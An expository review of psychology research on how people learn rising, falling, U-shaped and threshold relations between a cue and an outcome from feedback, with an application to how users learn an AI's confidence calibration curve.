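# Why people find it hard to learn negative and nonlinear relations between a cue and an outcome, and what this means for AI confidence scores

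## How people learn to predict from a cue, and what the shape of a relation is

People can learn from experience to predict one quantity from another, and how fast they learn depends on the shape of the relation between the two. They learn quickly when the predicted quantity rises in a straight line as the other increases. They take longer when it falls, and longer still when it rises and then falls, and some people never learn that it starts to fall.

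Psychologists established most of this between the 1960s and the 1990s, using line lengths and two-digit numbers. It matters again because many AI systems show a confidence score next to their answers. To judge how much to trust a score, people have to learn how often the AI is right at each level of confidence, which is the same kind of relation.

### One trial

Most of the evidence comes from a task called cue probability learning. On each trial, a participant sees a piece of information (the cue), predicts a quantity or event from it (the criterion), and then sees the correct answer. The experimenter does not explain the rule that connects the cue to the criterion, so the participant can learn it only from these answers, which are known as outcome feedback. Training usually takes several hundred trials, according to a review chapter by Busemeyer, Byun and colleagues, *Learning Functional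 Relations Based on Experience With Input-Output Pairs by Humans*.

Lichtenstein, Earle and Slovic (1974), in *Cue Utilization in a Numerical Prediction Task*, trained 40 students at the University of Oregon with cues that were two-digit numbers averaging 50. A student might see 64, estimate a second number, and then see what the second number was. One of the cues correlated .80 with the criterion, and for a cue of 64 that makes 61 the best available estimate. The number that came up could easily be 55 or 67, though, because the relation contained random error. So a student could know the rule perfectly and still miss on nearly every trial, with no direct way of telling a miss due to chance from a miss due to a wrong rule. (These students also got scatter plots between blocks of trials, which is more help than outcome feedback alone provides.)

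The same students then did a multiple-cue task, in which they had to predict the criterion without feedback from both the strong cue and a weaker one. They had learned the weaker cue separately, and it correlated .40 with the criterion. On one trial, ten students saw 64 on the strong cue, estimated 61.2 on average, and then saw 54 on the weak cue. Since 54 is also above average, they should have raised their estimates to 63, but all ten lowered them, to an average of 55.4. Multiple-cue tasks mix the difficulty of learning each relation with the difficulty of combining the cues, so single-cue tasks give clearer evidence about how the shape of a relation affects learning.

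Research on function learning uses nearly the same kind of trial, but the criterion often follows the cue without random error, and both tend to be physical magnitudes. In the display that Busemeyer and colleagues describe, a bar appears on the left, the participant draws a bar in the middle as a prediction, and the correct bar appears on the right. After training, participants take a test without feedback on cue values they have not seen before. *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences* (Herzog and Goldwater, 2025) describes a study by McDaniel and colleagues in which the rule was V-shaped and all the training values lay near the point of the V. Everyone could predict accurately between the training values. Beyond them, only some participants extended the arms of the V upward, while the rest predicted nothing higher than what they had already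 seen. A good score in training therefore does not establish that a person has learned the shape of the relation.

Researchers use the names for this kind of learning loosely. *Multiple-Cue Probability Learning*, an encyclopedia entry by Little and Lewandowsky (2012), lists function learning as a synonym for its subject. It also makes a useful distinction between discrete cues, such as a colour that is either red or green, and continuous cues, such as bars of different lengths. A relation can only have a shape if the cue values come in an order, so the experiments that matter here use lengths, numbers and other cues that run from low to high.

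### Six shapes

The table gives an invented example of each shape, with a criterion value for each of five cue values. Experimenters usually add random error to the criterion values. The last column shows the linear correlation, a number between −1 and +1 that measures how closely the points follow a straight line and whether the line rises or falls.

| Shape | Cue 1 | Cue 2 | Cue 3 | Cue 4 | Cue 5 | Linear correlation |
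|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive linear | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | +1.00 |
| Negative linear | 50 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | −1.00 |
| U | 50 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| Inverted U | 10 | 40 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| J-shaped | 14 | 10 | 14 | 26 | 46 | +0.86 |
| Threshold | 10 | 11 | 12 | 49 | 50 | +0.88 |

In a linear relation, the outcome changes by the same amount for each step up in the cue, rising if the relation is positive and falling if it is negative. A U-shaped relation falls and then rises, and an inverted U does the reverse. A J is a lopsided U with a short left arm and a long right one, and a reversed J is its mirror image. A threshold relation is nearly flat except for a sharp change at one point.

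Relations that change direction are nonmonotonic. The U, the inverted U and the J, as drawn here, are all of this kind. The threshold relation is far from straight, but it is monotonic because it never changes direction. The two straight lines and the two symmetric U's recur across the experiments in Holzworth's *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* (1999). De Klerk and Vroon added the J and the reversed J in 1974.

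### Scoring a learner

Counting correct answers works badly when the criterion is a number. Busemeyer and colleagues give the example of a doctor who predicts that an artery is 78% blocked when the true figure is 79%. The prediction is technically wrong but very good. Researchers therefore use mean absolute error, which is the average distance between prediction and criterion, or achievement, which is the correlation between a person's predictions and the criterion.

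Predictions can score well on one measure and poorly on the other. A person who has learned the positive linear relation in the table but always predicts 20 points too high has a perfect achievement of 1 and a mean absolute error of 20. Ganzach (2009) points out in *Coherence and correspondence in the psychological analysis of numerical predictions* that which measure matters depends on the purpose. Achievement suits someone choosing among applicants, who needs them in the right order, but someone forecasting the price of a financial instrument needs predictions close to the actual price.

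Random error also limits the highest achievement possible. If a cue correlates .80 with the criterion, a student who applies the correct straight-line rule perfectly scores .80. Achievement can fall below zero when a person expects a rising line but the actual line falls, because their predictions are systematically backwards. With no random error, that person would score −1.

### A perfect cue with a correlation of zero

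In the table's inverted U, someone who knows the rule can predict the criterion perfectly from the cue. Yet the linear correlation is zero, because it is based on multiplying each cue value's distance from the average cue (−2, −1, 0, 1, 2) by the matching criterion value's distance from the average criterion (−20, 10, 20, 10, −20) and adding up the products. The products are 40, −10, 0, 10 and −40, which sum to zero. The best-fitting straight line is therefore flat, at 30.

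A learner who considers only straight lines has a mean absolute error of 16 whether she predicts along the rising line in the table's top row, predicts along the falling line, or decides the cue is useless and answers 30 every time. With these numbers, she can't use her average error to choose between the lines or to tell that a different kind of rule would reduce the error to zero. Her achievement is zero with either sloping line and undefined with the flat one, where her predictions never vary and so can't correlate with anything.

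This matters if people expect a particular shape from the start. Ganzach reports that Brehmer, a central figure in this research, argued in 1980 that they do, starting with a positive linear strategy and changing it only after substantial outcome feedback. The J and the threshold relation are easier for someone using this strategy, because the best-fitting straight line misses by about 6 points on average for the J and about 7 for the threshold relation. A line that accurate is useful, and it may keep someone from looking for a better fit.

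The zero correlation also depends on which cue values appear. In the inverted U, the correlation is +.96 for a learner who sees only cue values 1, 2 and 3, and −.96 for one who sees only 3, 4 and 5. Each could settle on a straight line that predicts well for the values they have seen but badly on the other side of the peak.

### AI confidence as the cue

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, used an AI's displayed confidence as the cue. Each of their 200 participants completed 50 trials. In each trial, they watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw which colour the AI had picked as more numerous and its confidence to the nearest 10%. They judged the AI "correct" or "wrong" and saw the answer immediately. The colours were equal in number, so only the confidence score could help them judge.

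The relation that participants have to learn here is the AI's calibration curve, which plots the share of answers that are right at each confidence level the AI displays. If the AI displays 80% on fifty answers and 35 are right, the curve's height at 80% is 70%. A perfectly calibrated AI has a rising straight line for a curve. If accuracy stops improving above a certain confidence, the curve flattens, and if the most confident answers are less accurate than the fairly confident ones, it bends back down like the right-hand side of an inverted U. Li and Steyvers also included a "reverse confidence" condition, in which the curve falls because the AI was more often right when its confidence was low.

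The same shapes apply to confidence scores, but learning them is quite different because the criterion is now a yes-or-no event. With a numerical criterion, each trial gives a value somewhere near the curve. An AI's answer is either right or wrong, so each one counts as 0% or 100%. The user never sees 70% accuracy on a single trial and has to estimate it from many answers with similar confidence scores.

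An AI's confidence score is also a weak cue. Suppose a perfectly calibrated AI displays 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% equally often. A user who knows exactly how often the AI is right at each confidence level, and always predicts that rate, has an achievement of about .31. The Oregon students could have reached .80 because their cue was stronger.

Li and Steyvers deliberately made their relation far easier than that. An ideal observer could have judged the AI's correctness with 97% accuracy. The distributions they drew the scores from imply that, in their standard condition, an answer shown with 60% confidence was right about 96% of the time, and one shown with 40% confidence was right about 4% of the time. This is close to a threshold relation, and much sharper than the straight line of a well-calibrated AI.

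A yes-or-no response can also hide whether a person has learned the shape of the relation. If accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, a user should accept whenever the curve, the AI's accuracy at each confidence level, is above 50%. A bend that stays above 50% doesn't change that decision, though it matters to someone deciding which answers to double-check. The percentage of correct judgments is a sensible score when the outcome is simply right or wrong, but it is therefore a poor measure of whether a person has learned the curve. Li and Steyvers also computed something closer to mean absolute error. At each of the 11 displayed confidence levels, they took the gap between the AI's actual accuracy and the share of trials on which participants judged it correct, then averaged the gaps, giving more weight to levels that came up more often.

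### Where the order of difficulty comes from

The research goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who studied how people cope with individually unreliable cues. In a 1951 experiment, he and Herma put the heavier object in one hand more often than the other, at odds of 2 to 1 or 4 to 1, and found that this produced an illusion of weight. According to Holzworth, the next cue probability learning study was Smedslund's, in 1955. Smedslund concluded that people learn from several unreliable cues at once, but slowly and inefficiently, with large differences between individuals. In the 1960s, Kenneth Hammond and his students in the United States, and Mats Björkman and then his student Berndt Brehmer in Sweden, turned the task into a research programme. By 1999, Holzworth's literature search had produced 315 references.

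Busemeyer and colleagues used single-cue studies to rank relations by how hard they are to learn. Rising straight lines are easiest, followed by rising curves, then falling relations, then nonmonotonic ones. Cyclic relations, which go up and down at least twice, are hardest.

They call the order tentative, and some of its steps have more evidence than others. Many experiments compare monotonic with nonmonotonic relations, but only one, by Byun, compared a cyclic relation with a quadratic one (a quadratic is the usual formula for a U or an inverted U). The comparisons of rising with falling relations used straight lines. None of the generalisations behind the order directly compares a falling line with a rising curve, so the order of those two is inferred.

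*A rational model of function learning* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015) repeats most of this order and notes a possible exception to the rule that straight lines are easier than curves. It also collects average errors from several experiments. In one of Byun's, the average error was .18 for a straight line, .28 for a quadratic and .68 for a cyclic relation, as the order predicts. In another, it was .39 for a rising S-shaped curve, higher than for the quadratic. Because the errors come from separate experiments, we can't tell which of the two is harder, but they are a reason to doubt that every rising curve is easier to learn than every U-shaped one.

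## Learning that more of the cue means less of the outcome

People usually need more data to learn a negative linear relation than a positive one. Yet a cue that correlates −.80 with the criterion predicts it exactly as well as a cue that correlates +.80, and a statistician fitting a line needs no more data to find one slope than the other.

In one of the earliest comparisons that Holzworth lists, Björkman (1965) gave twelve-year-olds a paper-and-pencil task in which the cues and the correct answers were all lines of different lengths. Longer cues went with longer answers for one group and with shorter answers for another. The first group learned significantly better. It also did better on cue lengths that had not appeared in training, including some outside the training range, so the second group had learned the rule less well and had not just remembered fewer of the pairs it had studied.

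Naylor and Clark (1968) tested noisy relations. Nine groups of ten undergraduates each made 200 predictions from a single cue, and the correlation between cue and criterion differed by group, from −.80 to +.80 in steps of .20. According to Holzworth's summary, students' predictions followed the cue more closely than the criterion did when the relation was positive, especially if it was weak, and less closely when it was negative. Naylor and Clark thought that people tend to assume related things increase together, which would lead them to exaggerate positive relations and underestimate negative ones.

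Brehmer's 1973 experiments suggest that people's difficulty with negative relations is temporary. In three experiments with 96 high school students, he varied the sign and strength of the correlation, the slope of the line and the amount of random error. According to Holzworth, the students learned positive relations faster, but how well they finally did depended only on the strength of the correlation. By then their predictions followed the cue more closely than the outcome did, which Naylor and Clark's students had not managed with negative relations.

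Schmitt and Dudycha (1975), in *Positive and negative cue redundancy in multiple cue probability learning*, saw no such catching up. Their 80 psychology students used two numerical cues to predict a third number over 150 trials. On each trial, the students saw the cues on a screen for about 15 seconds while they made an estimate, then saw the correct answer alongside the cues for about 10 seconds. One cue had a correlation of .60 with the correct answer and the other .20. Both correlations were positive for half the students and negative for the other half.

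A student who used both cues as well as possible could have reached an achievement of about .95 in one experiment and .84 in the other. Even a student who ignored the weaker cue would have scored .60 by correctly predicting lower outcomes as the stronger cue rose. Yet the students with negative cues showed little or no learning after 150 trials. In the less noisy experiment, only the students with positive cues improved over the trials. Weak cues probably don't explain this. Schmitt had already run five similar experiments for a 1973 dissertation, and in two of them the cues had correlations of .80 and .60. Holzworth reports that students with negative cues learned little or nothing there too.

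### Slow learning or none at all

Brehmer's students eventually caught up in learning the negative relation, but Schmitt and Dudycha's students made no progress. The experiments differ in several ways, so comparing them can only suggest which differences affected the results.

Schmitt and Dudycha used two cues and Brehmer used one, so interference between them could explain the failure, but only if negative relations are easier to disrupt than positive ones. The students with positive cues faced the same interference and learned anyway. Brehmer found interference between cues in another 1973 study, in which students learned two single-cue tasks at the same time. Their responses differed too little between the tasks, compared with those of students who learned one task at a time. A weak cue also disrupted the learning of a strong cue more than a strong cue disrupted the learning of a weak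 one, and Schmitt and Dudycha's students had one of each.

Another complication in Schmitt and Dudycha's task was that, in half the groups, the two cues moved together so closely that the best formula gave the weaker cue a weight of the opposite sign to its correlation with the outcome. That rule is counterintuitive, but students with negative cues also failed in the remaining groups, where they only had to lower their estimates whenever either cue went up.

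Using a single cue, as Naylor and Clark did, didn't guarantee success either. Schmitt and Dudycha cite that experiment as an earlier case of the same failure, but Holzworth's summary supports a milder reading, in which the students made too little use of the negative cue rather than none. The number of trials doesn't explain the difference between the studies either, because Naylor and Clark gave their students 50 more than Schmitt and Dudycha did.

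If random error, the remaining explanation, were the main obstacle, people should do well without it. Malmi (1986), in *Intuitive covariation estimation*, included a condition without any. He asked students to imagine they were guidance counsellors looking at pairs of aptitude test scores, and showed them 100 pairs of three-digit numbers for about a second each. The students made no predictions while they watched. Afterwards, they saw ten new left-hand scores and typed the average right-hand score they expected for each. Malmi then calculated the correlation that these predictions implied. Each of the seven conditions had about 20 students.

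| Correlation in the pairs shown | +.63 | +.41 | +.20 | −.01 | −.43 | −.61 | −1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation implied by predictions | +.69 | +.60 | +.41 | +.51 | +.17 | +.19 | −.08 |

After watching 100 pairs in which one number fell in perfect step with the other, students on average predicted as if the two had almost nothing to do with each other. So noise is not necessary for the failure. (Brehmer's experiments also count against noise as the explanation. Oddly, his students learned faster when there was more random error.)

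Every number in the bottom row of the table, though, is higher than the one above it. When the two scores were unrelated, students predicted as if the correlation were about .5. Malmi suggests this may be because people like to answer with a number similar to the one they have just seen. Compared with that starting point, the students with the perfect falling relation had learned a good deal. On average, their predictions had moved from a clearly rising line to a flat one, but not to a falling one. Roughly half of these students gave predictions that rose with the cue and half gave predictions that fell, but only four had a steep falling line.

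In Malmi's second experiment, students saw the same pairs twice. In the −.61 condition, the implied correlation went from .14 after the first viewing to .06 after the second, and the number of students whose predictions fell as the cue rose went from four to eight out of 20. The change was in the right direction but too small to be statistically reliable. If people start by predicting that the outcome rises with the cue and move away from that slowly, many will have implied correlations near zero when a short experiment ends, and the researcher will record no learning. This may have happened to some of Naylor and Clark's students. The explanation fits Schmitt and Dudycha's students less well, because they showed no reliable improvement over 150 trials.

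The kind of cue also seems to matter. Malmi repeated the task with pairs of lines, and with lines paired with words that students judged for pleasantness or familiarity. In most cases their estimates reflected both the sign and the strength of the relation quite well, and the failure appeared only when the relation was negative and the cues were numbers. Björkman's children, who worked with lines, did learn the negative relation, though less well. Schmitt and Dudycha used numbers, as would an AI that displayed low confidence scores when it was most likely to be right.

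The outright failures to learn a negative relation come from experiments with numbers, and the most complete of these come from experiments with two sets of numbers at once. Noise may make learning harder, but people can fail without it.

### Why the middle of the range misleads

One experiment found no disadvantage for falling lines. Eisler and Spolander (1970) taught 21 sixth graders to match one distance marked on a line with another. Two groups of seven learned a rising relation and one group of seven learned a falling one, and according to Holzworth all three performed about equally well. With groups this small, a moderate difference could easily go unnoticed. But Eisler and Spolander also controlled an important factor by making the correct answers equally far from the cues overall in every group, as measured by the sum of the squared differences.

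For example, with cue values of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, a child who copies the cue is right every time under the rule y = x, but misses by 80, 40, 0, 40 and 80 under y = 100 − x. Comparing these two rules is therefore partly a comparison between a task that children can do by copying and one that they can't. It would be fairer to compare the falling line with a rising line whose answers were all about 57 higher than the cues, because copying fails there too and the sum of squared differences between cues and answers is the same.

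To find out why people have difficulty with negative cues, Slovic (1974) had 83 paid undergraduates predict one number from another. His first experiment independently varied the sign of the relation and the similarity between the cue and the criterion, which he called compatibility. According to Holzworth's summary, compatibility was the major determinant of learning. Much of the difficulty with negative relations may therefore come from having to give answers that don't resemble the cue. This would also explain Eisler and Spolander's result, and it fits Malmi's experiment, in which students who saw unrelated scores still gave high answers to high numbers.

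In a second experiment, with 54 students, Slovic took out the middle values of the cue. The falling line became much easier to learn.

The two rules above show why. At a cue of 50, y = x and y = 100 − x both predict 50. At 55, they predict 55 and 45. The predictions differ widely only near the ends of the range, such as at a cue of 90, where they are 90 and 10. A student who believes that the line rises can therefore see many trials in the middle of the range without finding a serious reason to doubt it.

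Random error makes this worse. Suppose the cue and criterion both follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, as two-digit numbers in these experiments often roughly do, and correlate at −.80. The table compares the best predictions from the true falling line with those from its mirror image. The last column gives the share of trials on which random error puts the correct answer closer to the wrong line.

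| Cue | Falling line (true) | Rising line (false) | Answers closer to the rising line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 39% |
| 55 | 46 | 54 | 25% |
| 60 | 42 | 58 | 9% |
| 65 | 38 | 62 | 2% |

The feedback favours the wrong rule almost two times in five when the cue is 52, but hardly ever when it is 65. But about 68% of the cues on a bell curve fall within one standard deviation of the mean, here between 40 and 60. Because the evidence in a trial grows with the square of the gap between the two rules' predictions, those trials supply only about 20% of the evidence that distinguishes the rules. The 38% of trials with cues between 45 and 55 supply about 3%.

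A weaker negative correlation is even harder to tell from a positive one. Over a whole session, the answers fall closer to the rising line than to the falling one on about 20% of trials if the correlation is −.80, on 30% if it is −.60, and on 44% if it is −.20. Schmitt and Dudycha's two negative cues had correlations of −.60 and −.20, so a student who thought the weaker cue was positively related to the outcome would have found support for this on nearly half the trials.

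Ambiguous feedback alone doesn't explain why falling lines are harder to learn than rising ones. Trials in the middle of the range are just as unhelpful for telling the lines apart when the true line rises, yet people learn rising lines quickly. The difference must come from the learner's expectation that the line will rise. Ambiguous feedback does no harm when that expectation is correct, but a learner whose expectation is wrong needs feedback that clearly contradicts it, and the middle trials don't provide any.

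Slovic explained his results in a similar way, in terms of people's ability to test hypotheses about the relation. Another possible explanation is that, with the middle values gone, students could do well by remembering that high cues go with low outcomes and low cues with high outcomes, which is simpler than learning a line. Asking students who had trained only on high and low cues to predict from cues in the middle would help distinguish the two explanations. Students who had learned a line should give middling answers, but students who had learned two categories might not.

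### A rule that people have to work out

Malmi mentions that Slovic asked his students how they arrived at their predictions. They described adding a constant to the cue, dividing it by something, multiplying it, and so on. With positive numbers, these three operations all give a bigger answer for a bigger cue, whether you add 12 to the cue, halve it, or multiply it by 1.5. To get a falling line, a student has to subtract the cue from a constant, which is less obvious.

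People who do discover the rule can predict well straight away. In Malmi's condition with a perfect negative correlation, two students noticed that the numbers in each pair always had the same sum and used this to work out their answers, even though he had chosen three-digit numbers and a pace of one pair per second to make such arithmetic difficult. Malmi replaced these students because he was studying intuition.

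This suggests that people can learn a rising relation without much thought but have to work out a falling one by reasoning. The most direct evidence comes from Rolison's (2009) doctoral thesis, *Implicit and Explicit Processes in Multiple Cue Judgement*. Rolison distinguishes two ways of learning from feedback. In explicit learning, people form a hypothesis, check it against the feedback and can afterwards state the rule. This takes effort and uses working memory, the limited capacity to hold information in mind while using it. In implicit learning, experience gradually shapes people's predictions, and they may be unable to say how they make them.

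In eight experiments, Rolison trained people on several cues at once with noisy feedback, then tested them without feedback. In one experiment, some participants had an on-screen notepad for their hypotheses. He found clear evidence of explicit processing when people learned negative cues, but none when they learned positive ones. Performance on the tasks that required explicit processing correlated with working memory capacity and with how much participants could state explicitly while they were learning.

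The memory load could come from having to correct a wrong first guess. A person who expects a rising line and gets a falling one first has to notice that their predictions are too high when the cue is high and too low when it is low. No single trial shows this pattern, so they have to hold several in mind. They then have to think of the reversed rule and remember to test it on the next few trials, steps that a person whose first guess was right can skip.

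Rolison also gave people something else to hold in memory while they made predictions, and this did not disrupt their judgements once they had learned the task. This suggests that people need working memory to discover a falling relation but not to keep using it, which would fit Brehmer's finding that students learn falling relations more slowly but end up just as accurate. However, the extra load may have been too light to make a difference, so this is weaker evidence than the link with memory capacity. That link is a correlation, and people with more working memory capacity tend to differ in other ways, including general reasoning ability, that could explain why they do better with negative cues.

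Malmi's experiments with lines are harder to reconcile with the thesis that falling relations always require deliberate reasoning. If that were true, students should have done badly with negative correlations for both lines and numbers, but they did badly only with numbers. Perhaps people can see that long lines go with short ones but can't see in the same way that 460 goes with 340. If so, Rolison's conclusion holds for the kind of task he used, in which people learn several cues at once, but not for every falling relation.

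People can also learn the rule from someone else. In a study by Earle (1973), students could learn to use a positive linear rule from the task alone. Holzworth reports that they could use a negative linear, U-shaped or inverted-U rule only after exchanging information about its form with a partner who had learned it.

Labels can sometimes help people learn negative relations too. Muchinsky and Dudycha (1975) had 160 undergraduates predict a criterion from two cues. When the cues were called only "Cue 1" and "Cue 2", students did better with positive relations. When the task was to predict a loan applicant's credit score from monthly debt and number of creditors, they did about equally well with positive and negative ones. This effect is not reliable, since Holzworth also lists a 1973 dissertation in which Muchinsky used the same labels and students still did better when more creditors meant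 a higher credit score.

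## Learning U-shaped and inverted-U relations

A learner who expects a rising line and meets a falling one only has to correct the direction. With a U or an inverted U, the learner has to discover that the outcome rises with the cue in one part of the range and falls in another, and then find the turning point. Dracup (1975), in *Linear and Nonlinear Cue Utilization in the Identification of Individual Members*, gives the example of a recruiter who thinks salesmen of average intelligence are more likely to succeed than brighter or duller ones.

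Busemeyer and colleagues rank U-shaped and inverted-U relations as harder to learn than monotonic ones, citing nine studies. In one of them, Delosh (1995), people learned a quadratic relation more slowly than either a falling line or a rising curve that gets steeper. So neither falling nor curving alone makes a relation as hard to learn as the quadratic one, though the combination might.

### A curved cue beside a straight one

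Several early experiments gave people one cue with a straight-line relation to the criterion and another with a curved one. Hammond and Summers (1965) did this in response to earlier studies, which had suggested that people use cues in a straight-line way. Dracup says Hammond and Summers thought this proved little, because nobody had shown that any other way would have worked better in those tasks.

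In one study, 30 people were asked to make 100 predictions from printed cards. Each card had two scores on the front, both on ten-point scales, and the correct answer on the back. The answer was the first score plus the sine of the second, so it rose steadily with the first score and rose and fell in a wave with the second. There was no random error, so someone who used both cues correctly could predict every answer exactly. But a person could do quite well without learning the curve, because the best straight-line formula explained half of the variation in the answers, which is equivalent to an achievement of .71.

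Some people knew only that they had to predict the answer from the two scores. Others also knew that one relation was linear and the other was not, and a third group also knew which cue on the cards had which relation. Holzworth reports that people improved overall and in their use of the nonlinear cue, and that the instructions made a difference. Dracup reports that in the two groups with task information, the linear and nonlinear parts of the relation contributed about equally to achievement. In the group that had only outcomes to learn from, most of the achievement came from the linear part, even after 100 trials with no noise.

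Summers and Hammond (1966) repeated the design with 90 people, using three mixtures of linear and nonlinear variation in the criterion and three levels of task information. Holzworth reports that both factors affected how accurate people were and how much they relied on each cue. People's use of the nonlinear cue therefore depended on how much of the criterion it accounted for and what they had been told about it, rather than on a fixed preference for the linear cue.

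### Telling the line from the bend

Achievement is a single number, so it can't show which part of a relation someone has learned. Researchers in Hammond's tradition take it apart with the lens model equation, which gets its name from Brunswik's picture of cues as a lens between a person and the thing they are judging. The researchers fit the best straight-line formula to the correct answers, then fit another to the person's predictions. Each formula captures part of the variation and leaves a remainder. Then:

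achievement = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

Re is the correlation between the correct answers and the values from their formula, and Rs is the same correlation for the person's predictions. G is the correlation between the two formulas' values, and it measures how well the person has detected the linear part of the task. C is the correlation between the two remainders. Erratic predictions also leave a remainder, but it matches the task's remainder only by chance, so a high C means that the person's predictions curve where the correct answers curve.

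For a perfectly symmetrical inverted U with one cue, Re is zero, so achievement depends entirely on the second half of the equation.

The equation also helps to interpret a puzzling result from Hammond and Summers's experiment. Dracup reports that straight-line formulas explained only 21% to 42% of the variation in people's predictions, compared with 50% for perfect predictions. People might have been using the curved cue, or their predictions might have been erratic. But someone who has learned nothing about the curve can reach an achievement of at most .46 if a straight-line formula explains 42% of the variation in their predictions, and .32 if it explains 21%. Dracup describes the actual achievement as quite high, so erratic predictions can't be the whole explanation, and at least the people with task information must have learned a good part of the curve.

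Sheets and Miller (1974) used this kind of breakdown to study 80 male undergraduates learning multiple-cue tasks with positive linear, negative linear, U-shaped or inverted-U relations. According to Holzworth, the students learned the two linear relations better, and Sheets and Miller attributed the difference to detection, because students given linear relations detected them more accurately than students given nonlinear relations did.

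They also noticed that the U-shaped and inverted-U groups differed in how well they detected linearity. They inferred that students start out expecting a rising line and look for linearity before they begin to find the bend. Presumably, their reasoning is that turning a U upside down reverses any slight slope it has. Expecting a rising line would then match the slope in one group's task and contradict it in the other's, whereas students with no expectation should do equally well in both groups. This evidence is indirect, because they inferred what students did first from a difference between two groups.

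### First the slope, then the bend

De Klerk and Oppe (1972) looked at the order of learning more directly by tracking how people's predictions changed with practice. They used a single cue, so no second cue could interfere. The relation was either linear or quadratic, with less or more random error in the feedback. Holzworth reports that people found the linear relation easier and that more error made the task harder. People with the quadratic relation improved the linear component of their predictions before the quadratic one.

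These components measure separate properties of a set of predictions. The linear component is the overall slope from one end of the cue range to the other, and the quadratic component is how far the predictions bow upwards or downwards in between. For a symmetrical inverted U, the correct slope is zero, so learners who start by predicting a rising line have to flatten its slope to improve the linear component. The table illustrates this sequence with invented predictions for the inverted U from the first section.

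| Predictions | Cue 1 | Cue 2 | Cue 3 | Cue 4 | Cue 5 | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising line | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 16 | 40 |
| Flat line | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 16 | 20 |
| Shallow hump | 20 | 35 | 40 | 35 | 20 | 8 | 10 |
| Correct answers | 10 | 40 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Switching from the rising line to the flat one does not reduce the average error, but it halves the largest error. A learner who wants to avoid large errors therefore has a reason to switch.

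A researcher who measures only achievement will miss this step and will then see a perfect 1 for the shallow hump, because achievement doesn't depend on the hump's height. As with Malmi's negative correlations, people who are still giving up the rising line when an experiment ends will appear to have learned nothing.

De Klerk and Oppe's explanation, which they called the progression hypothesis, is that people start with the simpler components of a relation and move to the more complex ones with practice. They had only 16 participants, which is few for a claim about the order in which people learn. But Sheets and Miller reached the same conclusion from a different kind of evidence, and so did Brehmer in 1974, when he asked students which rules they were testing.

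### Learning the curve from a partner

Earle (1970) provides the strongest evidence that people can fail to learn a curved relation from outcomes. He had 40 male students at the University of Oregon work in pairs. Each student first did 60 training trials, predicting a number from two numerical cues. Half learned to use one cue by a linear rule, and the other half learned a nonlinear rule. The pairs then did a task in which a linear cue and a nonlinear cue were equally useful.

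In ten of the pairs, both partners had learned the same rule. If that was the linear rule, they had to work out the curve from the outcomes alone. In the other ten pairs, one partner knew the linear rule and the other knew the nonlinear one. These mixed pairs adapted significantly better. Holzworth reports that this was because the students with linear training could not learn to use the nonlinear cue from the task alone.

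In a 1973 chapter, Earle reported that students who started with the nonlinear rule could learn a linear one without help from a partner who already knew it. Having to switch rules therefore doesn't fully explain the failure of students who started with the linear rule, since both groups had to switch. Practising the linear rule may still have done particular harm by confirming what students probably already expected, which could have made them slower to consider anything else for the second cue.

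Twenty students in Earle's experiment were trained on a nonlinear rule during the first 60 trials, and those in the mixed pairs knew it well enough for their partners to benefit. Holzworth doesn't say whether the twenty had anything besides outcomes to learn from. A curved relation may be much easier to learn when it is the first relation a person meets and the only one that matters.

In another study in the 1973 chapter, students learned about as well alone as with a partner, unless the partner could tell them something relevant to the task. The students with linear training had lacked information about the shape of the relation, the same information that Hammond and Summers had supplied in their instructions.

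Two studies that Brehmer published in 1973 show that learning from a partner can also do harm. In one, 48 pairs of undergraduates worked on two-cue tasks with a linear and a nonlinear cue, and in some conditions only one of the cues was valid. When students who had started with the valid cue joined partners who relied on the useless one, they began to use the useless one too. In the other study, with 54 pairs, students gave too much weight to what their partners told them and too little to the feedback. Trusting a partner over the outcomes is a good way to learn a U-shaped relation from someone who knows it, but students can pick up a partner's mistakes just as easily.

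### A nonlinear cue gets less weight

In these studies, Brehmer mainly wanted to know how much students would use each cue. In the study with 48 pairs, students relied more on cues that were more valid. But they gave the nonlinear cue less weight than the linear one, and less still when they had to use it together with a linear cue. Their achievement was lower when only the nonlinear cue mattered than when only the linear one did, and lower when both mattered than when only one did.

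If a linear cue draws attention away from a nonlinear one, most of the experiments in this section underestimate how well people can learn a U or an inverted U by itself. Hammond and Summers, Earle and Brehmer all paired a nonlinear cue with a linear one, and Sheets and Miller also used several cues. The effect probably occurs because the linear cue quickly improves predictions, which leaves people with fewer large errors to explain and so less reason to suspect that the other cue is useful.

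Sheets and Miller found that people detected the bend poorly, but Brehmer's study with 54 pairs seems to contradict this. Brehmer varied how much of the criterion depended on each cue, in five conditions. Holzworth reports that students learned the systematic features of the task, including the bend, equally well in all five. Their achievement was lower in the mainly nonlinear conditions because they used the cues less systematically there.

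The difference in procedure could explain this. Brehmer's students could learn from a partner as well as from feedback, and Earle's results suggest that people learn nonlinear rules from a partner. Students who get the rule from a partner still have to apply it consistently on every trial, but students who learn only from outcomes also have to work out the rule themselves.

### Quick judgement and careful analysis

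Earle's doctoral dissertation, also from 1973, is about how people should learn an inverted U. His participants had 90 trials with two cues, one useless and the other with an inverted-U relation to the criterion. The relation was exact for half of the participants and contained a little random error for the rest, so perfect knowledge of the rule would give the second group an achievement of only .95.

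Earle encouraged some people in each group to judge intuitively. He told them to be quick and go by their immediate impressions, and he steered them towards a graphical display of the cue values. He told the others to reason slowly and deliberately, pointed them to the numerical values and gave them paper and pencil. These analytical participants did better than the intuitive ones when the relation was exact, but worse when it was noisy.

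A small amount of noise was enough to reverse the result. An achievement of .95 leaves only about 10% of the variation in the criterion unexplained, compared with 36% for Naylor and Clark's strongest cues. Without noise, someone looking for a formula can test each candidate exactly and reject it after one miss. With noise, even the right formula misses on most trials, so an analyst who expects exact answers will reject it too. Earle followed Brunswik in thinking that analysis produces large errors when it goes wrong, while intuition is usually close but rarely exactly right.

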